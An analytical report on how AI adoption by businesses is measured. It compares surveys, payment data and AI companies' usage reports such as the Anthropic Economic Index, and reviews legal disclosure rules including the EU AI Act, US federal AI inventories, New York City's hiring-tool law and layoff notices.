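Survey results for small businesses can depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, reports that 66% of small businesses use AI, up from 23% in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). For the previous year's edition, the Chamber surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). In the Census survey, no size group below 250 employees had a rate above 34% in autumn 2026, so including medium-sized firms can't by itself explain the Chamber's higher figure. The Chamber's respondents may be more interested in technology,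 or its question may be easier to say yes to.

The Goldman Sachs figure is higher still, at 86%, but all 2,473 respondents were graduates of the bank's programme for small-business owners. Owners who make time for such a programme are probably more willing than others to try new tools. The Tribune notes that the results don't represent all small businesses. Only 18% of the AI users, or about 15% of all respondents, said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. An article could accurately report either 86% or 15%, depending on how it defined adoption.

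Ramp's customers are unusual too. In retail, 49.9% of them paid for AI in September 2026, while the Census rate was around 14% in May. In the information sector, the figures were 79.9% and 39.7%. The months differ, but AI use didn't grow nearly fast enough over the summer to explain such gaps. Since the gaps exist within sectors, Ramp's many technology customers can't be the only reason its overall rate is high. A shop that manages its spending through Ramp is apparently more likely to buy AI than a typical shop.

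New customers can also change Ramp's rate. TechInformed reported that 56% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in July 2026, when the data covered more than 70,000 businesses. In September, the rate was almost the same, but the data covered more than 85,000. AI buying may have levelled off, or more existing customers may have started paying for AI while new customers lowered the overall rate. Ramp could show which happened by also publishing a rate for businesses that were customers throughout.

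### What payment records miss

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or understanding of a question, but they show only purchases. Ramp acknowledges its rate is probably too low because it misses free tools and AI accounts that employees pay for themselves.

Payment records can also miss AI that comes with other software. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, writes in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the company probably undercounts businesses that use Google's Gemini models at no extra charge through Google's office software. The Tribune reports that 54% of the Goldman Sachs graduates who use AI rely on features in existing software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or the AI agents in QuickBooks, an accounting program. Most also use separate chatbots, so payment records might still identify some of them.

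JPMorganChase's measure of small businesses that pay for AI has the same difficulty. The bank's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* excludes free tools, custom-built systems and AI features inside other products. It also separates "adopters", which have paid for AI at least once, from "users", which paid during a particular period. A firm that cancelled its only subscription two years ago still counts as an adopter, so the share of adopters in a given group of firms cannot fall. In Ramp's index, the firm would drop out the month after its last payment.

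Ramp's count can also overstate how much businesses use AI, because a business with a hundred employees counts as soon as it pays for one subscription. The median business that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, while the median among the top 1% was $9,567.53. These amounts are probably more informative than the adoption rate, but they don't show whether anyone used what the business bought.

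Ramp sells software for managing AI spending, and more companies might buy it if they worry about their AI bills. This commercial interest is a reason to read Ramp's interpretation of the payment records carefully, though not to doubt the records themselves. In its method statement, Ramp explains why its rate may be too low for American businesses but doesn't mention that its customers' habits may make it too high.

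Kharazian was right to criticise the old Census question. He quotes a Census Bureau document about test interviews in which some respondents first answered no, though they used AI for tasks such as hiring or accounting. But the new wording closed only a small part of the gap between the Census rate and Ramp's.

### Staff who don't tell their employer

Employees who use AI without telling anyone could make the firms' figures too low. Surveys by The Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024, both cited by Allen, found that a significant amount of AI use at work happened without the knowledge or approval of management or IT departments. These surveys are old, and employers have since had time to buy tools and set rules.

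Two surveys from 2026 provide newer but less direct evidence. The polling company Ipsos conducted both for the US Chamber of Commerce's charitable foundation. One questioned 1,070 small-business workers in May, from a randomly recruited panel. Half of them used AI at work (U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 2026). When asked how adoption had come about, 19% said mostly through employees exploring tools on their own, and 11% said mostly through guidance from the organisation.

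Ipsos also asked 750 owners and operators of businesses with up to 500 employees who had driven adoption. *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026) reports that 29% said mostly the leadership, 26% said leaders and employees equally, and 19% said employees. Owners and workers therefore mentioned employee-led adoption equally often, and disagreed mainly about how much the leadership had contributed. This suggests that many owners know what their staff are doing. But neither result measures secrecy, and owners could not have reported use that their staff had completely hidden from them.

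Executives who don't know about some of their employees' AI use will report too little of it. Unreported use therefore can't explain why executives' figures are higher than workers', and better information would widen that gap. Allen also doubts that unreported use is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, because executives already report so much AI use.

But it could help explain why the Census figures are low. About 41% of workers used generative AI in late 2025, but only 32% of employees worked at firms that told the Bureau they used AI. Even if everyone at those firms used it, another 9% of workers must have used it elsewhere. Some of these are government staff or self-employed people, whom the Census survey excludes. However, it is very unlikely that everyone at the AI-using firms used it, so many of the other users must have worked at firms that answered "no" or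 "do not know".

Secrecy is only one possible reason for those answers. In the Ipsos survey, 43% of workers at firms with two to nine employees used AI, so at least one person used it at roughly 43% of such firms or more. But only about a fifth of firms that size told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they used AI. Hiding chatbot use is hard in an office of five people, so more often the owner probably knows about it but doesn't count it as the business's own, or the use fell outside the two weeks the Census Bureau asked about.

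Unreported use may therefore account for part of the gap between workers' figures and the Census's, but these surveys can't show how much. A researcher could find out by surveying employees and managers at the same firms, and asking the employees whether their managers know they use AI.

### Which measure answers which question

Allen recommends the Census survey for estimating the share of American businesses that use AI. It is the only one of these measures that uses a random sample drawn from nearly all American businesses. Ramp's sample is larger, but its size doesn't make up for including only Ramp customers.

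The RPS is the best source for the share of workers who use generative AI. It also shows that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

Allen suggests using the SBU to estimate the share of employees whose firm has AI of some kind, and calls its rate a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work. That claim is a little too strong, since an employee can open a free chatbot at a firm whose executives report no AI. The SBU and its sister surveys are more useful for measuring how executives expect AI to affect productivity and jobs. The figures above are a year old, though Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the questions twice a year from 2026.

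Ramp's index is most useful for seeing quickly which AI companies its customers are paying. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by this measure in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By September, the figures were 43.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI.

The measures differ much less in growth than in level. The RPS rate rose by 10 percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and Ramp's rose by 12 in the year to September. The Chamber's rate rose by 8 points between its last two editions, and the Goldman Sachs rate rose by 9. The Census rate rose by nearly 8 points between mid-November 2025 and the start of November 2026, although the Bureau changed the question again shortly before the end of that period.

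## What AI companies' usage reports show about their customers

Payment records show that a business bought AI, but only the vendor can see what the business asked it to do. Several AI companies publish totals from their logs in usage reports. Anthropic's report, the Anthropic Economic Index, has covered use of its AI model, Claude, since December 2024. The September 2025 edition was the first to examine business customers (Anthropic, 2025). Of the requests sampled from customers' own software, 77% showed automation, meaning that Claude did the task with little input from a person. In Anthropic's chat product, about half did.

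### From a conversation to a percentage

Anthropic samples traffic from Claude.ai, its chat website, and from its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to Claude. API customers are mostly businesses and developers. An insurer, for example, could use the API to have Claude summarise every incoming letter without anyone opening a chat window.

The sample leaves out a lot of business use. Anthropic drew the million API transcripts for the September 2025 edition from customers that made up only about half of its direct API traffic. The index also misses companies that reach Claude through another firm's cloud service. The results also depend on when the data was collected, and until 2026 each edition used data from a single week. Coursework, for example, fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly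 because students in some countries were on holiday.

Claude reads the transcripts so that Anthropic's staff don't have to. Anthropic called its tool for this Clio, and later Anthropic Insights. The company has compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers write a fixed list of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers each question for each conversation. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open-ended questions, and Claude writes a short description of each group.

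Having Claude read the conversations instead of people protects privacy, but it also makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody compares Claude's answers with the conversations. A badly worded question can put thousands of conversations in the wrong group. Claude will also answer when it has almost no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. Questions about harm are riskier still, because if Claude has no way to answer "no issues", it will find a problem, however small, in every conversation. The success rates Anthropic publishes for Claude's work are also based on Claude's own judgments.

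Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. The match shows what kind of work people bring to Claude, but not what their job is. When Anthropic surveyed users in 2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Personal questions can also be matched to an occupation. The average wage for the tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, mostly because people asked more simple questions, such as about sports results and the weather, and did less of their coding there.

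In API traffic, the index can count one piece of programming work many times, though it counts a long chat only once. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits the work into many smaller requests, and the index treats each one as a separate task.

Finally, the tool drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts, so that nobody can pick out a person or a company. This also tends to remove unusual business uses. If one large bank has built something with Claude that no other customer has, the tool would drop a group made up only of that bank's requests, however many there were. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies with outside researchers. It decided this after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one group to a popular open-source project, though they failed to identify any user.

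### What the index shows about business use

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types. Two count as automation. In "directive" conversations, someone hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, and in "feedback loops", the person mostly reports results back to Claude. The other three count as augmentation. In these, people learn something, refine a piece of work with Claude or ask it to check their own work. In August 2025, 77% of API conversations were automation and 12% were augmentation, with the rest in neither category. On Claude.ai, 49% were automation and 47% were augmentation.

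The 77% figure doesn't measure how much work businesses have handed over to AI, because a transcript contains only what passed between the customer's software and Claude. API requests come from programs, so often no person was there to take part in the exchange. If an insurer's program asks for a summary of a letter and a claims handler later corrects it, the transcript still looks fully automated. The figure is therefore weak evidence that nobody checks the results, though it is good evidence that businesses build Claude into their software in a different way from how people chat with it.

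The findings about tasks are easier to interpret. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the API sample in August 2025. In the next edition, based on November 2025, Anthropic (2026) put them at 46%, and one task, correcting software errors, accounted for one in ten API records. Office and administrative tasks, such as managing email and processing documents, rose three percentage points to 13%. The ten most common tasks together grew from 28% of API traffic in August to 33% the following February. In August, the more expensive kinds of task were also the more common ones, so price doesn't seem to have deterred customers.

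The index's results look quite different from those of the Census Bureau's supplement, in which firms that used AI named sales and marketing most often, ahead of information technology. Both can be right, because the Bureau counted each firm once while the index counts requests, so one software company that sends many requests can outweigh thousands of shops.

Automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November as augmentation rose to 52%. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how quickly people were handing over work. The 77% figure for automation in API traffic also dates from August 2025 and is out of date. In the March 2026 edition, which used a week in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" and that augmentation there had increased only slightly. If both descriptions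 are right, a growing share of API traffic must fit neither category. Claude Code may be the reason, since it had come to make up a large share of the sampled traffic and a fragment of a longer programming job could be hard to classify. Anthropic put the numbers in an appendix chart and didn't explain the fall in the main text.

The newest edition is from June 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic listed the index as last updated on 26 June. For this edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with a small sample from every day. It also had Claude classify what each conversation produced, published separate monthly figures for the API, and linked usage data to survey answers from about 9,700 users.

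In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, conversations about work most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and draft emails (7%). Anthropic put the equivalent API figures in the appendix, so the main text adds little about the software that businesses build with Claude. People writing a blog post typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork, but give a single instruction in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork sessions. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more to Claude on the same tasks, and a gap remained when both products ran on the same model.

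The automation rate an AI company reports depends partly on which products the report covers. A report that covered only chat would make Claude's users look more collaborative than one that also covered Claude Code.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, is OpenAI's main study of its chatbot. It used an automated system to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The sample excluded business and enterprise accounts and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Writing was the most common use at work.

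Only about 4% of all ChatGPT messages were about programming, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025. The two products probably attract different people, but OpenAI also counted messages rather than conversations and used a narrower category than Anthropic's. The two reports don't show how much of the gap comes from real differences in use.

OpenAI covers companies in a separate report, *The State of Enterprise AI*, from December 2025. OpenAI counted more than 7 million workplace "seats", or user licences, and said enterprise customers sent about eight times as many messages a week as a year earlier. A seat, like a payment record, doesn't prove that anyone used the product. The report also includes a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, who said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. The workers estimated their own savings, and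 all worked at companies that had chosen to buy OpenAI's product.

Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate what share of a country's working-age population uses generative AI. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products, then adjusts for how many people in each country use other devices or have no internet access. For the second half of 2025, it estimated the share at 16.3% worldwide and 28.3% in the United States. These figures count people and include private use, so they aren't business adoption rates. They also depend heavily on the adjustments, especially in countries where few people use Microsoft's products.

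### What the reports can support

Logs record what people did, whereas surveys rely on people to remember the past two weeks and decide whether a spam filter counts as AI. Logs are also far more detailed. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025, while the Census Bureau's supplement had 15 business functions. In the three months to February 2026, two uses of Anthropic's API at least doubled their share: automated sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and automated trading and market monitoring. The Census questionnaire would not have shown the change in sales work, because a firm would have ticked "sales and marketing" both before and after.

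Logs can also show changes within days. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. But the public gets these data only when the company chooses to publish them. Anthropic didn't update its index between late June and mid-November 2026, while the Census Bureau released new figures every two weeks.

Each AI company sees only its own traffic, which limits what its usage reports can show about businesses, many of which buy from more than one provider. Ramp's figures for September 2026 imply that at least 28% of its customers, or about half of those that bought AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these firms moved its programming from Claude to an OpenAI model, Anthropic would see a decline in coding and OpenAI would see growth, even though the firm's use of AI hadn't changed.

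The index mostly consists of percentages, which can fall while use grows. Management tasks dropped from 5% to 3% of Claude.ai conversations in the first nine months of data. Anthropic notes that the number of such conversations rose significantly, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the totals.

The reports rarely show which industry a request came from or what it was for. A software company might use Anthropic's API to run a chatbot for hundreds of hotels, and the guests' requests would all appear to come from one account. Anthropic can see that the requests are about bookings but may not know that hundreds of businesses depend on the chatbot.

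AI companies also have a commercial reason to show that customers use their products more and trust them with more. There is no sign that Anthropic invents figures, and some of what it publishes is unflattering. For example, it disclosed that coordinated abuse seemed to account for a notable part of the activity in Utah, the US state with the second-highest use per person. Bias in what a company chooses to emphasise would be harder to detect. Anthropic put the 77% in the main text of one edition, with a comment about large economic consequences, but put the numbers for the sharp fall in the appendix of another.

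Usage logs also don't show what happens after Claude gives its answer. To find out, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies for *Working with AI* (2026). Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI, but automation had eliminated a job entirely and put someone out of work at only two, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article in Hungarian. One manager complained that staff spent the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, because the sample wasn't random and included only Anthropic customers, which left out companies that had tried Claude and given it up.

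### Counting code on GitHub

Outsiders can count some uses of AI in programming without any company's help. Programmers save changes to their code in "commits", and many store them on the website GitHub. When Claude Code makes a commit, it normally adds a line naming Claude as a co-author. Anyone can search public projects for that line.

Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The article doesn't say who counted the commits. It also puts the platform-wide total at 275 million commits a week.

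If 2.6 million is 4.5% of public commits, there are about 58 million public commits a week, or about a fifth of all commits. The rest would be in private repositories, which outsiders can't search and where most companies keep their commercial code. Claude's share there could be much higher than 4.5%, because companies pay for programming tools, or lower, because some restrict them.

The label is unreliable even in public projects. Programmers can switch it off, and code that someone copies from a chat window doesn't carry it, so the count misses some of Claude's work. Commits also vary in size, from a single corrected comma to a whole new program. An AI tool that saves its work after every small step will produce more commits than a person who saves once a day, even if both write the same amount of code. The label also doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

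GitHub had about a billion commits in 2025, or about 19 million a week, according to The Next Web. If the weekly figure of 275 million was counted in the same way, activity has grown about fourteenfold, and public commits that carry Claude's name account for only 1% of the increase. AI tools probably account for much of the rest, but the labels aren't enough to confirm it. The 4.5% figure shows at most that one vendor's tool was in wide, open use among people who publish their code. It can't be converted into a share of businesses or of software.

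### What outside researchers can check

Anthropic releases data with its index, including each task's share of use, the split between automation and augmentation, and an overview of API use. Other researchers have used these data. One example is the 2025 "Canaries" study of young workers' jobs by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index*, an unsigned online guide. The study found that employment of young workers had fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work. If Claude misjudges what counts as automation, the mistake carries over into research that uses the data this way.

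Outsiders can also use the released data to check Anthropic's arithmetic. In March 2026, the company wrote that the share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai had fallen by 18% since August 2025. But the figures in its main texts are 36% for August and 35% for February, a fall of about 3%. There may be a good explanation, such as a change in method or sample.

Outsiders can't reclassify the conversations using only totals. A researcher who thinks Anthropic's definition of automation is too broad, for example, can't apply a narrower one.

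In 2026, Anthropic tried a partial solution by letting three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, write their own questions and have Claude answer them for about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The researchers never saw the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats in which people use AI more casually. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories with Claude data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a problem with the wording.

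The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of Claude.ai conversations while Claude assisted, and that more than half of conversations involved handing over a task with serious consequences, such as a legal or financial one. The first result sounds more reassuring than the index, which counted close to half of Claude.ai conversations in late 2025 as automation, but the two can both be true. Someone who tells Claude exactly what to write, and gets it on the first attempt, has set the direction and has also had a "directive" conversation, which the index counts as automation. Different questions about similar data can leave very different impressions, which is a good argument for letting outsiders choose the questions.

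METR is using Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time AI saves programmers. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. These estimates rely on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated, but the guesses could still be consistently too high.

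Anthropic seems to have given the groups real freedom. It could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, and it altered or withheld less than 5% of the results in each study. But it chose the groups, all of which it already knew, and ran the tool itself. The sample is a more serious limit for studying business use, because the conversations all came from people on Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so no outside group in the pilot could check the 77%, or anything else the index shows about API customers, against the underlying traffic.

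## What organisations that use AI must disclose

AI companies choose what they publish about their customers, but the law sometimes requires those customers to disclose how they use AI. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires businesses in general to publish what they use AI for. The rules cover particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and often require an organisation to inform only the people directly involved.

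Disclosures about AI go to different audiences. A job applicant may get a notice that software will score her application, and workers may hear that their employer is about to introduce an AI system. Regulators may receive an assessment of a system's risks. Investors read company filings, and the public can read registers and published audits. Only the filings, registers and published audits show outsiders which organisations use AI. A notice to an applicant describes one use at one employer, and nobody compiles the notices. A regulator may know much more, but outsiders learn it only if the regulator publishes it.

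### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into some regulated products. Deployers were due to comply from August 2026, but in July the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that delay the duties for many systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

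The EU did not delay some lighter duties, such as labelling deepfakes, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator. The main duties on deployers are these:

| What the deployer must do | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Label deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) | Anyone who sees or hears them | August 2026 |
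| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | The people affected | August 2026 |
| Tell people when a high-risk system in a listed field makes or helps make a decision about them | The people affected | December 2027 |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | Workers | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
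| Assess a system's effects on fundamental rights (public bodies and some firms, such as banks that score borrowers) | The regulator | December 2027 |
| Register the use of a high-risk system in an EU database (public bodies only) | The public, with exceptions | December 2027 |

Of these, only the database will give outsiders an overall view, and private businesses don't have to register their use of AI in it. It will list a town council that assesses benefit claims with AI, but not a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI. Outsiders will be able to look up the screening software, because developers must register high-risk systems, but they won't be able to find out who uses it.

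Some public bodies' uses of AI will also stay hidden. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities must register their high-risk systems in a section that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go into national registers. There are good reasons to keep smugglers from learning how a border-screening model works, but the public also won't learn that the model exists, and someone can lose their freedom or their asylum claim because of a mistake by such a system.

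Developers can sometimes decide that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register such systems. The Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but simplified the information developers must submit, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). So outsiders will at least be able to see which developers have exempted themselves.

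### Registers of government AI use

The United States and Britain already have public registers of AI in government, which give some idea of how the European one might turn out.

Most US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 of the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies have deployed or piloted only 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so about half of the entries don't describe AI in use.

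The growth rate is also less certain than it looks. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, because its figures imply a total of about 2,130 uses for 2024. Some of the growth probably comes from clearer instructions, which OMB revised in both years. NASA's reported uses rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for over a fifth of the increase in OMB's figures. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the growth probably reflects both more use of AI and better reporting, as well as NASA's increase.

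The inventory has large gaps. The Defense Department and certain intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security and research uses. According to Brookings, the inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Agencies also differ in what they count as a use of AI. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. Each entry counts once, so a chatbot for ten people counts the same as one for a whole department.

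Agencies have also left out much of the information about risk. They must mark a use as "high-impact" if AI output is the principal basis for certain important decisions, and then describe how they test and monitor it and how people can appeal. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this information. The definition of high-impact also leaves room for judgement. In 2024 it covered AI that "significantly influences" a decision, and when the wording changed, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Under the new wording, Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as not high-impact if AI wasn't the principal basis for the decision, while Customs and Border Protection, which is also in the Department of Homeland Security, still marked such uses as high-impact.

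GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already told fifteen agencies to add missing information to their inventories and make those inventories follow the guidance.

Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which public bodies explain how an algorithmic tool works and how it affects decisions about citizens. The standard became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. By April 2026 the register had 125 records, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*.

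The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. According to the OECD article, the government kept this promise, but it didn't cover the attached public bodies or tools that departments introduced later. Outsiders also can't tell whether departments identified all their tools. The British register focuses on tools that affect citizens, while the American inventory includes back-office tools and projects still in development, so the 125 British records don't show that the British government uses far less AI than the American one.

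Australia requires its government agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but researchers found that many of these statements were uninformative or difficult to locate (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city's latest annual list had a record number of entries, but the list alone doesn't show whether agencies are using more AI or reporting more of the AI they already use.

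### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best evidence on whether private employers disclose their use of AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or select people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

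In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two shops buy the same program, which scores applicants from 1 to 100. The law applies to the shop that rejects everyone below 60, but not to the one that tells its managers to treat the score as one consideration among several. Neither an applicant nor a researcher who visits both websites can see the difference.

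For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the documents of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or sent their notices by email. Others may have had an audit done but decided that publishing it was too risky. Outsiders can't call a missing document a violation because they don't know whether the employer had to publish anything, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". The study therefore couldn't measure how many employers failed to comply.

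Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish, which may partly explain why the published results look so good. US federal agencies generally treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. For example, if 50% of men and 40% of women get through, the ratio is exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach that level, but nearly all the ratios in the audits that the students found were above it.

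A longer search also turned up few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, report spending hundreds of hours to find 116 of them by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference doesn't measure violations. The search took so long partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Many audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that tools that seemed to meet the four-fifths standard could often fail it once these applicants were counted.

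The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Few applicants would have known to complain anyway, because applicants who get no notice can't tell whether the employer owed them one.

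The Comptroller found that published audits were often deficient and that the city missed this, but did not establish how many employers wrongly exempted themselves. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Stricter enforcement may lead to more and better audits, but an employer can still lawfully avoid the duty by giving the software's score less weight.

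### Layoff notices

Large American employers generally have to warn their workers and the state before a mass layoff. In 2025, New York State began asking on its notice form whether automation was a reason for the layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer's notice cited AI over the following year.

Elsewhere, employers do attribute job cuts to AI. The consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded in the United States. SkillSyncer, which also tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 rounds of layoffs by July, and employers had named AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of them, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Neither count is specific to New York,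 so they don't prove that anyone answered the state's question falsely. But if AI contributed to around a fifth of job cuts, at least a few New York notices should have mentioned it.

The difference is probably partly because the statements have different audiences. A company that tells investors it is replacing staff with AI may sound modern and efficient, even if it is cutting jobs because sales are weak. On a state form, the same claim brings no benefit and may attract attention from unions and politicians. The form also leaves employers unsure what counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York's figure of zero is probably too low, and the counts based on public statements may be too high.

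California will require more detail. Under a law from September 2026, an employer must say so if AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". It must also list the jobs affected, the work it will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish a summary of these notices and quarterly totals. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027. These requirements will make it harder for employers to file vague notices, but employers will still decide whether AI was a substantial cause.

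Layoff notices also miss jobs that disappear gradually. California's rules apply to layoffs of at least fifty people, so a company that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to report. Reduced hiring may well be a more common effect of AI than layoffs, since the customers Anthropic's economists interviewed reported it far more often.

A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would cover some of these missing jobs. Businesses with more than 50 employees in the state, and all publicly traded ones, would have to report each year how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI and how many posts they had left unfilled. They would also have to describe how often they use AI and how people oversee it, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). That is more than any survey asks, but the public would see only totals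 by sector, region and business size. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026. In late August, its supporters were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. Both were still proposals in early December, according to Giella.

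### Statements to investors and customers

Publicly traded companies must tell investors about matters important enough to affect investment decisions, but this doesn't require them to list every use of AI. In June 2026 the software company Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. National Law Review notes that the filing discussed AI adoption separately. A reader can't work out from those two statements how many of the 21,000 jobs, if any, AI replaced.

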